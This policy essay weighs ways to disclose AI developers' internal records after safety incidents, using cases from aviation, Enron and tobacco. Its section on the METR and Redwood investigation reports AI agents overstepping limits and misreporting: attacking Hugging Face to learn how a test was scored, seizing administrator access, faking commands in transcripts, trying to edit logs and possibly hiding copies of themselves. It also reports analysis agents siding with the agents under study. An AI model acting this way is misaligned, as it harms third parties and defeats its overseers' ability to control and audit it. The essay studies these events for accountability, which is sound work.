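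A different law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) withhold safety reports that airlines and their staff volunteer, if releasing them would discourage people from sending more. Pilots, controllers and mechanics can also report mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before it shares the reports. The FAA generally does not use these reports to punish people, unless the reports concern accidents or crimes. If someone reports an accidental violation within ten days, the FAA will usually also waive the penalty, even if it learns of the violation another way.

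Aviation therefore publishes findings while protecting much of the raw material. FERC did nearly the opposite. An investigator could treat an AI developer's messages as aviation does, publishing an account of who knew what and quoting the relevant messages. But this works only if the public trusts the investigator to choose the quotations. Some people have proposed creating such an investigator for AI.

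The comparison with cockpit recorders has other weaknesses. Pilots have to talk to each other to fly the plane, so a recorder captures most of what matters, but office staff can have a difficult conversation in person and leave no record. Aviation accidents are also well understood, and the industry has a long tradition of reporting, while people at AI companies still disagree about what counts as an incident.

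Protected reports also help only if somebody acts on them. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, DC, killing 67 people. The NTSB then reviewed years of voluntary reports and flight data and found that planes and helicopters had often come dangerously close there. This information was available before the crash, but nobody had used it to move the helicopter route.

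### Rules that could keep people writing

A publisher can reduce the harm to candour in several ways, though each has its own problems.

The company or regulator could publish a short account soon after the incident and hold back the messages for years, until most of the people involved have moved on. But the Federal Reserve's members became more guarded even with a five-year delay. AI also changes so quickly that after five years the messages would be of little use to anyone trying to prevent a similar incident, though they would still interest historians.

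Colleagues and future employers can often guess who someone is even when a role label such as "tester" or "security engineer" replaces the name, just as they can when a code replaces it. Employees probably worry about these readers most.

Before publishing a warning, the publisher should ask its author whether they want their name on it, since some will want the credit. The company should also promise not to punish anyone for an honest warning that turns out to be wrong or embarrassing. But an employer can always give another reason for firing someone. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI fired a safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objection and accused her of sexual discrimination, which she denies.

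One way to protect employees who write down safety concerns is to make the employer prove why it fired them. California already does this for legally protected reports. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. Extending the rule to more kinds of safety warning would help, though some employees might then file warnings mainly to make themselves harder to fire.

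A company that has to keep its messages cannot delete them to avoid publication. SB 53 imposes a small duty of this kind. A developer that redacts a safety document it must publish has to keep the unredacted information for five years, but the law does not require it to keep the chats in which staff discussed the document.

Financial firms have much stricter record-keeping duties. US brokers must keep messages about their business for years, so many of their staff moved to WhatsApp and personal texts. Since 2021 regulators have fined firms more than $2 billion for failing to preserve those messages. An AI developer could police private phones, as OpenAI reportedly did with the three researchers, but that would probably frighten people more than the prospect of publication.

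Requiring written records of a few important things may work better than trying to capture everything. Before a risky test or a launch, the company could record each safety objection, who answered it and why it decided to go ahead. The two OpenAI employees' complaint would then have had a dated answer from a named executive. Lawyers can easily tidy such records into bland forms, so the person who objected should write their own part and keep a copy. An outside reviewer could then privately ask a few of the people who objected whether the record matched what they had said.

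## Choosing between public release, restricted access and an outside investigation

A written answer to a safety objection helps the public only if someone outside the company reads it. FERC let everyone read almost all of Enron's released emails, but a publisher has at least four narrower options: a curated public archive, restricted access for approved researchers, an outside investigation that ends in a public report, and disclosure to a regulator alone. When fewer people see the messages, a redaction mistake does less harm, but everyone else has to trust the people who did see them.

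Enron is still the main example of full public release. Anyone can use the mailboxes without asking permission, whether to check FERC's account of the energy crisis or to study something FERC never considered. But nobody can undo a mistake in the release, which is why people were still finding employees' social security numbers ten years later.

### Public archives of tobacco and opioid documents

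In the 1990s American states sued cigarette companies over the cost of treating smokers, and the lawsuits forced the companies to hand over millions of internal documents. Settlements in 1998 required the companies to make these public. In 2002 the University of California, San Francisco opened a searchable library of them, which now holds more than 14 million documents. A 1969 memo with the line "Doubt is our product", from Brown & Williamson, is one of the best known.

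An archive like this is less skewed than a set of court exhibits, because it also includes documents that the company handed over but neither side used. Later readers can use it to answer their own questions. In 2000, a committee appointed by the World Health Organization (WHO) used the tobacco documents to show how cigarette companies had tried to undermine the WHO's work against smoking, an issue the American states had not sued over.

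UCSF and Johns Hopkins University opened a similar archive for the opioid industry in 2021. A year later they added more than 1.4 million documents that Mallinckrodt, a maker of opioid painkillers, had agreed to disclose when it settled the claims against it.

These archives tend to come late, because a company rarely agrees to one until it is losing. Some of the tobacco documents were over 40 years old when the public first saw them. The cigarette companies withheld many others as legally privileged, often without good reason. In April 1998, after a Minnesota court had rejected the companies' claims of privilege, a House committee put about 39,000 of these documents on the web. The committee had subpoenaed them, and a committee could do the same with an AI developer's messages.

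California could ask for a public archive if it settles its lawsuit against OpenAI. The state's ban on revealing subpoenaed information probably wouldn't prevent this, since OpenAI would have agreed to the publication. But the archive would contain only what the state's lawyers had requested. If they asked only about the summer of 2026, for example, it would omit any warning from 2024.

### Email that researchers have to sign for

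The Avocado Research Email Collection is the closest thing to a restricted version of the Enron corpus. The Linguistic Data Consortium, a group at the University of Pennsylvania that distributes data for language research, released it in 2015. It has about 938,000 emails and 325,000 attachments from 279 accounts at a defunct technology company, referred to as "Avocado" to hide its real name. A university has to sign a licence, and each researcher has to sign a separate agreement that limits what they may reveal about the people in the emails.

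The Avocado collection suits most of the software research done with Enron's email, and it includes attachments, which the popular Carnegie Mellon version of the Enron email lacks. Another team with a licence can repeat an experiment and check the result. But researchers can't use the collection to hold anybody accountable, because they can't tell the public which company they are writing about.

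A licence for an AI developer's messages would have to let researchers name the company and publish their conclusions. Researchers would also need a way to check that they had received the right data. Facebook gave approved academics data about what its users saw and shared, but admitted in 2021 that the data left out about half of its American users. Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, noticed the problem because the figures did not match a separate report Facebook had published.

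Restricted access can also turn into public release by accident. If 200 researchers each have a copy, and each has a 0.5% chance of losing or leaking it, the chance that at least one copy gets out is about 63%. Letting researchers use the files only in a secure room is much safer, though it favours those who can afford to travel there.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

An outside investigation lets a few people read the evidence and tell everyone else what it means. The most important example in AI is METR and Redwood Research's investigation after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000.

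OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and how they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the cybersecurity test had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement left out how training had produced that behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern and how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. OpenAI's own investigation and its plans for fixing the problem were also out of scope.

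OpenAI chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July. It said that a model first gained administrator access to the system hosting the agents' message board on 26 June, and that the last significant attack on Hugging Face was on 13 July. These dates excluded the message boards that agents had used in May and their later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

The investigators had trouble getting a complete set of records. On their first visit, at the end of July, OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts it had selected, then about 200 more. They received the full contents of the message board late on the last day and wrote in their draft that they could not draw confident conclusions.

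On the second visit, the investigators tested how much they were missing. They took 100 random messages from the board, of which 15 were about the Hugging Face attack, and looked for the agents that had written those 15. They found only three. OpenAI repeated the test with more messages, estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity, and invited them back. On the third visit, OpenAI provided about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. This time they could trace 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in the collection.

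An investigator could test a collection of staff messages in the same way. They could pick 100 random emails that mention a chat thread or document and check whether the company had handed over the thread or document each one mentions. If the company had provided only 30, the investigator would know to ask for more.

By the end, METR had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted for one another. Its investigators also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. METR could not run the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either.

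METR's two main sources of data included no staff email or chat. All 70,000 messages came from agents, and none of the seven questions was about what OpenAI's staff knew or why they let the test continue. The investigation therefore can't replace the release of staff messages, although it is the closest outsiders have come to a proper investigation of an AI incident.

### How far readers can rely on the findings

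Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), so three people could not have read them in six days. AI agents did most of the analysis, and the three people read selected passages themselves. The agents produced more than a thousand pages, with some serious mistakes. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

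The analysis agents also tended to side with the agents they were studying. One summary failed to make clear that an agent's action against Hugging Face was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another agent to review the case, it concluded that the summary might have made the behaviour sound too worrying.

METR used GPT-5.6 Sol for this work, and about 5% of the agents in the incident ran on the same model. METR did not notice the model lying in its analysis, but was not confident that it would have caught a lie. A model from another company would have been a better choice for at least some of the work, if OpenAI had allowed it.

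Some of the records were unreliable too. Agents had faked commands in some transcripts, and by the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, they had gained enough access to delete or edit messages on it. METR saw attempts to do this but no successes, and thought it unlikely that agents had changed much. Staff who delete chats cause a similar problem, but an investigator can question them under oath.

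Readers also saw much less of the evidence than the investigators did. The private version of the report quoted over 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the published version to thirty, citing its intellectual property, so METR paraphrased some of the others. Company staff commented on the drafts' structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response.

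The terms did not stop the investigators from giving their own opinions later. Cotra wrote on Substack that the attack seemed to her more than halfway to a complete AI takeover, according to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*. Her judgment is more alarming than the report's careful answers to its seven questions, and readers can weigh it against the published evidence.

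### The case for the investigation, and its critics

METR called the exercise "an excellent precedent". OpenAI gave outsiders access while its own investigation was still going on, answered their questions and shared more data when they found gaps. It also let them use its models at very high speed, which they needed to analyse so much in the time available.

The investigation also corrected the public account of the attack. Platformer's columnist admitted wrongly telling readers that the agents broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to their test, when they were mainly trying to find out how it was scored. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found METR's report far more revealing than OpenAI's own, which disappointed him. He thought OpenAI's report mostly confirmed known facts and showed little reflection on decision-making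 or safety culture.

METR's report could not provide what Mowshowitz complained was missing, because OpenAI's decisions were outside its scope. Anyone answering METR's seven questions would probably not have found the emails in which two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring.

Critics objected most to how much control OpenAI had. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, of the legal research group LawAI, pointed out that the only people known to have examined the incident had the company's consent, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*. Others called the team too small and the scope too narrow. They also argued that METR can't be fully independent if OpenAI decides whether to invite it back.

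The dates METR's investigation covered are probably the most serious problem. OpenAI reported that between 13 and 19 July, agents gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters. Platformer notes that this was outside METR's scope and that OpenAI published very little about it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that the public evidence could not rule out that agents had set up lasting hidden copies of themselves inside the company, though he doubted that they had. An investigator who could choose the dates would surely have looked into the incident.

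Still, the critics' objections are mostly reasons to give investigators more access, and OpenAI had no legal duty to give them any. METR's report was much better than having only the company's account.

### Evaluators who work inside the companies

Investigators who arrive after an incident have to learn how the company works before they can make much progress. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. METR had already tried a lighter arrangement. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models.

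Anthropic's arrangement with independent evaluators began in October with six METR staff, who received company equipment and desks and could use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto the publication of METR's conclusions but can require METR to redact some information. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it doesn't publish everything itself because some of the information could help malicious users or is commercially sensitive.

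These redactions can be extensive. In November METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it, which is a lot to ask because METR says much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

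OpenAI's programme, which it announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, involves METR and three other organisations that study AI models: Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their tasks are more limited:

- Apollo is sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them safe and under control. In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it says OpenAI agreed that it could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.
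- Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, but agrees that it falls short of the promise.

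Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had already argued in September that METR could not do for Anthropic what a government supervisor does for a bank. METR has too few staff, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. This is a good reason not to treat METR as a regulator, but METR can still tell the public when a company has hidden something important, which no one could do before.

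Embedded evaluators may also miss the decisions that staff messages would reveal. Apollo's and Transluce's tasks cover how models behave and how OpenAI tests them, but not what managers did with a warning. After an incident, a company could ask its embedded evaluators to read the relevant staff messages. It should write this access into its agreement with them beforehand, because executives facing a scandal will have strong reasons to refuse.

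### A federal investigator for AI incidents

Arnold and Llerena want Congress to create a federal body that could investigate without the company's permission. It would have experts on its staff, could demand documents and testimony, and could bring in groups such as METR. According to Common Dreams, their model is the National Transportation Safety Board. To protect developers, they would let investigations begin only after clearly defined triggers, limit each one to the incident, and legally protect some confidential information. One agency would take the lead so that a company did not have to answer to several at once.

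An outside investigator can publish evidence along with its findings, as the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) does. For each major accident, the NTSB opens a public docket with technical reports, interviews and selected company records. After a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines plane in January 2024, the agency released more than 3,800 pages before its hearing that August, including interviews with workers at the Boeing factory. Readers could compare workers' and managers' accounts without Boeing having to publish everyone's email.

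A federal law also keeps the NTSB's conclusions about causes out of lawsuits for damages. This gives people less reason to treat its investigators like opposing lawyers, and a similar rule could make AI developers more willing to cooperate.

The legal power to demand records does not help an investigator if the records don't exist. The NTSB repeatedly asked Boeing who had removed and refitted the panel in the factory, and Boeing could not find any paperwork for the job. Someone investigating an AI company could have the same problem if staff discussed a risky test only by phone, so the law should require companies to keep certain records as well as hand them over.

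Congress would also have to avoid defining the incident under investigation too narrowly. A narrow definition could repeat the problem with METR's dates by preventing an investigator of the July attack from asking about warning signs in May. It would be better to require a link to the incident instead of setting fixed dates, so that the investigator could trace the causes back as far as they go.

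### Telling only a regulator

Disclosure only to a regulator is the least open option. Bank supervision largely works this way, since examiners can read a bank's internal records and discuss problems with its managers in private. The FTC's demands to OpenAI and Anthropic may have a similar result. *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the agency wants records of AI safety incidents, most of which it would have to keep confidential.

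Confidential disclosure to a regulator can work well when the regulator acts on what it learns. A bank can admit a weakness without panicking its customers, and an AI developer could describe an unfixed flaw without helping attackers. But outsiders can check only what the regulator chooses to tell them, and the regulator may have its own failures to hide.

This failed at Silicon Valley Bank, which had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors when it collapsed in March 2023, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve published this figure the following month, in a review that also criticised its own supervisors for not acting more forcefully. Customers and investors learned of the warnings too late to put pressure on the bank.

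### A worked choice

Suppose an AI developer sells an agent that handles repeat prescriptions for pharmacies. After an update, the agent doubles the dose on several hundred prescriptions, and eleven people end up in hospital. A tester had reported a similar error two weeks before the update. The company has 400,000 messages from the staff who worked on the agent and must decide who may read them.

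To compare the options, assume that:

- 20,000 messages are about the update or come from the surrounding discussions.
- 2% of all messages contain sensitive personal data, which makes 8,000 in total and 400 among the 20,000.
- 400 messages contain dangerous technical detail, such as a way past the agent's safeguards. Half of these are among the 20,000, because people discussing a failure often explain how it works.
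- The search for messages to redact has 99% recall.
- Two reviewers check each message before publication, at $1 per reviewer. To find the 20,000, someone first has to read 8,000 messages once, at the same price, to train a search program.
- Everyone else costs $15,000 a month. Restricted access needs two people for as long as it lasts, an outside investigation needs five for four months, and a regulator needs three for four months.

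| Form of access | Accountability | Research value | Privacy | Security | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full public release | High, if someone finds the important messages | Highest | About 80 sensitive messages become public | About 4 dangerous messages become public | $800,000 |
| Curated public archive | High, if the selection is fair | Good for studying this incident | About 4 become public | About 2 become public | $48,000, plus hosting |
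| Restricted access | Moderate, and slow | High for approved researchers | Researchers may see all 8,000 | Depends on preventing leaks | $360,000 a year |
| Outside investigation | High, if the investigators are independent and can read staff messages | Low | Investigators see all 8,000; the public sees only checked quotations | Small risk from the report | $300,000 |
| Regulator alone | Low, unless the regulator acts or publishes | Almost none | Officials see all 8,000 | Small risk, unless someone hacks the regulator | $180,000 |

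These cost estimates are rough, and a real company would also pay lawyers. Reading staff messages would be much easier than reading METR's transcripts. At 200 tokens each, all 400,000 messages come to about 80 million tokens, perhaps as many as a few dozen of those transcripts contain. On its last visit, METR could process 400 million tokens a minute. At that rate, a model could read every message in about 12 seconds. People would still have to check what it found, so most of the budget goes on staff.

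Narrowing the release from 400,000 messages to 20,000 cuts the number of exposed sensitive messages by 95% but only halves the number of dangerous ones. A security specialist should therefore read all 20,000 before anyone publishes them, even if software has already checked them.

The best choice is an outside investigation followed by a curated archive. The investigators would read everything and, within a few months, publish a report explaining who saw the tester's warning and why the update went ahead. They would already have found the 20,000 relevant messages, so the company could review and publish those for another $40,000. The total of $340,000 is less than half the cost of full release, and outsiders could still check the report against the published messages.

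They would also need some assurance that the investigators hadn't left out anything important. Someone the company did not choose could read 2,000 random messages from the 380,000 that remain private. If none of them was relevant, that person could be 95% confident the investigators had missed fewer than about 570 relevant messages. The company should keep the private messages in case a court or a later investigator needs them, and could let researchers apply for approval to study them.

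This choice depends on who runs the investigation. If the company picked the investigators, set the dates and redacted the report, as OpenAI did, the archive would matter more because readers would have more reason to check the findings. If a federal body ran it, a docket with a few hundred of the most important messages might be enough.

The choice also depends on how dangerous the technical details are. Leaking two ways to trick a pharmacy agent would be bad, but the company could probably block them within days. If the agent had instead helped someone make a dangerous pathogen, leaking even one message would be unacceptable. The company should then publish only the investigators' report, after a specialist has checked every line, and leave the messages with the investigators and the regulator.
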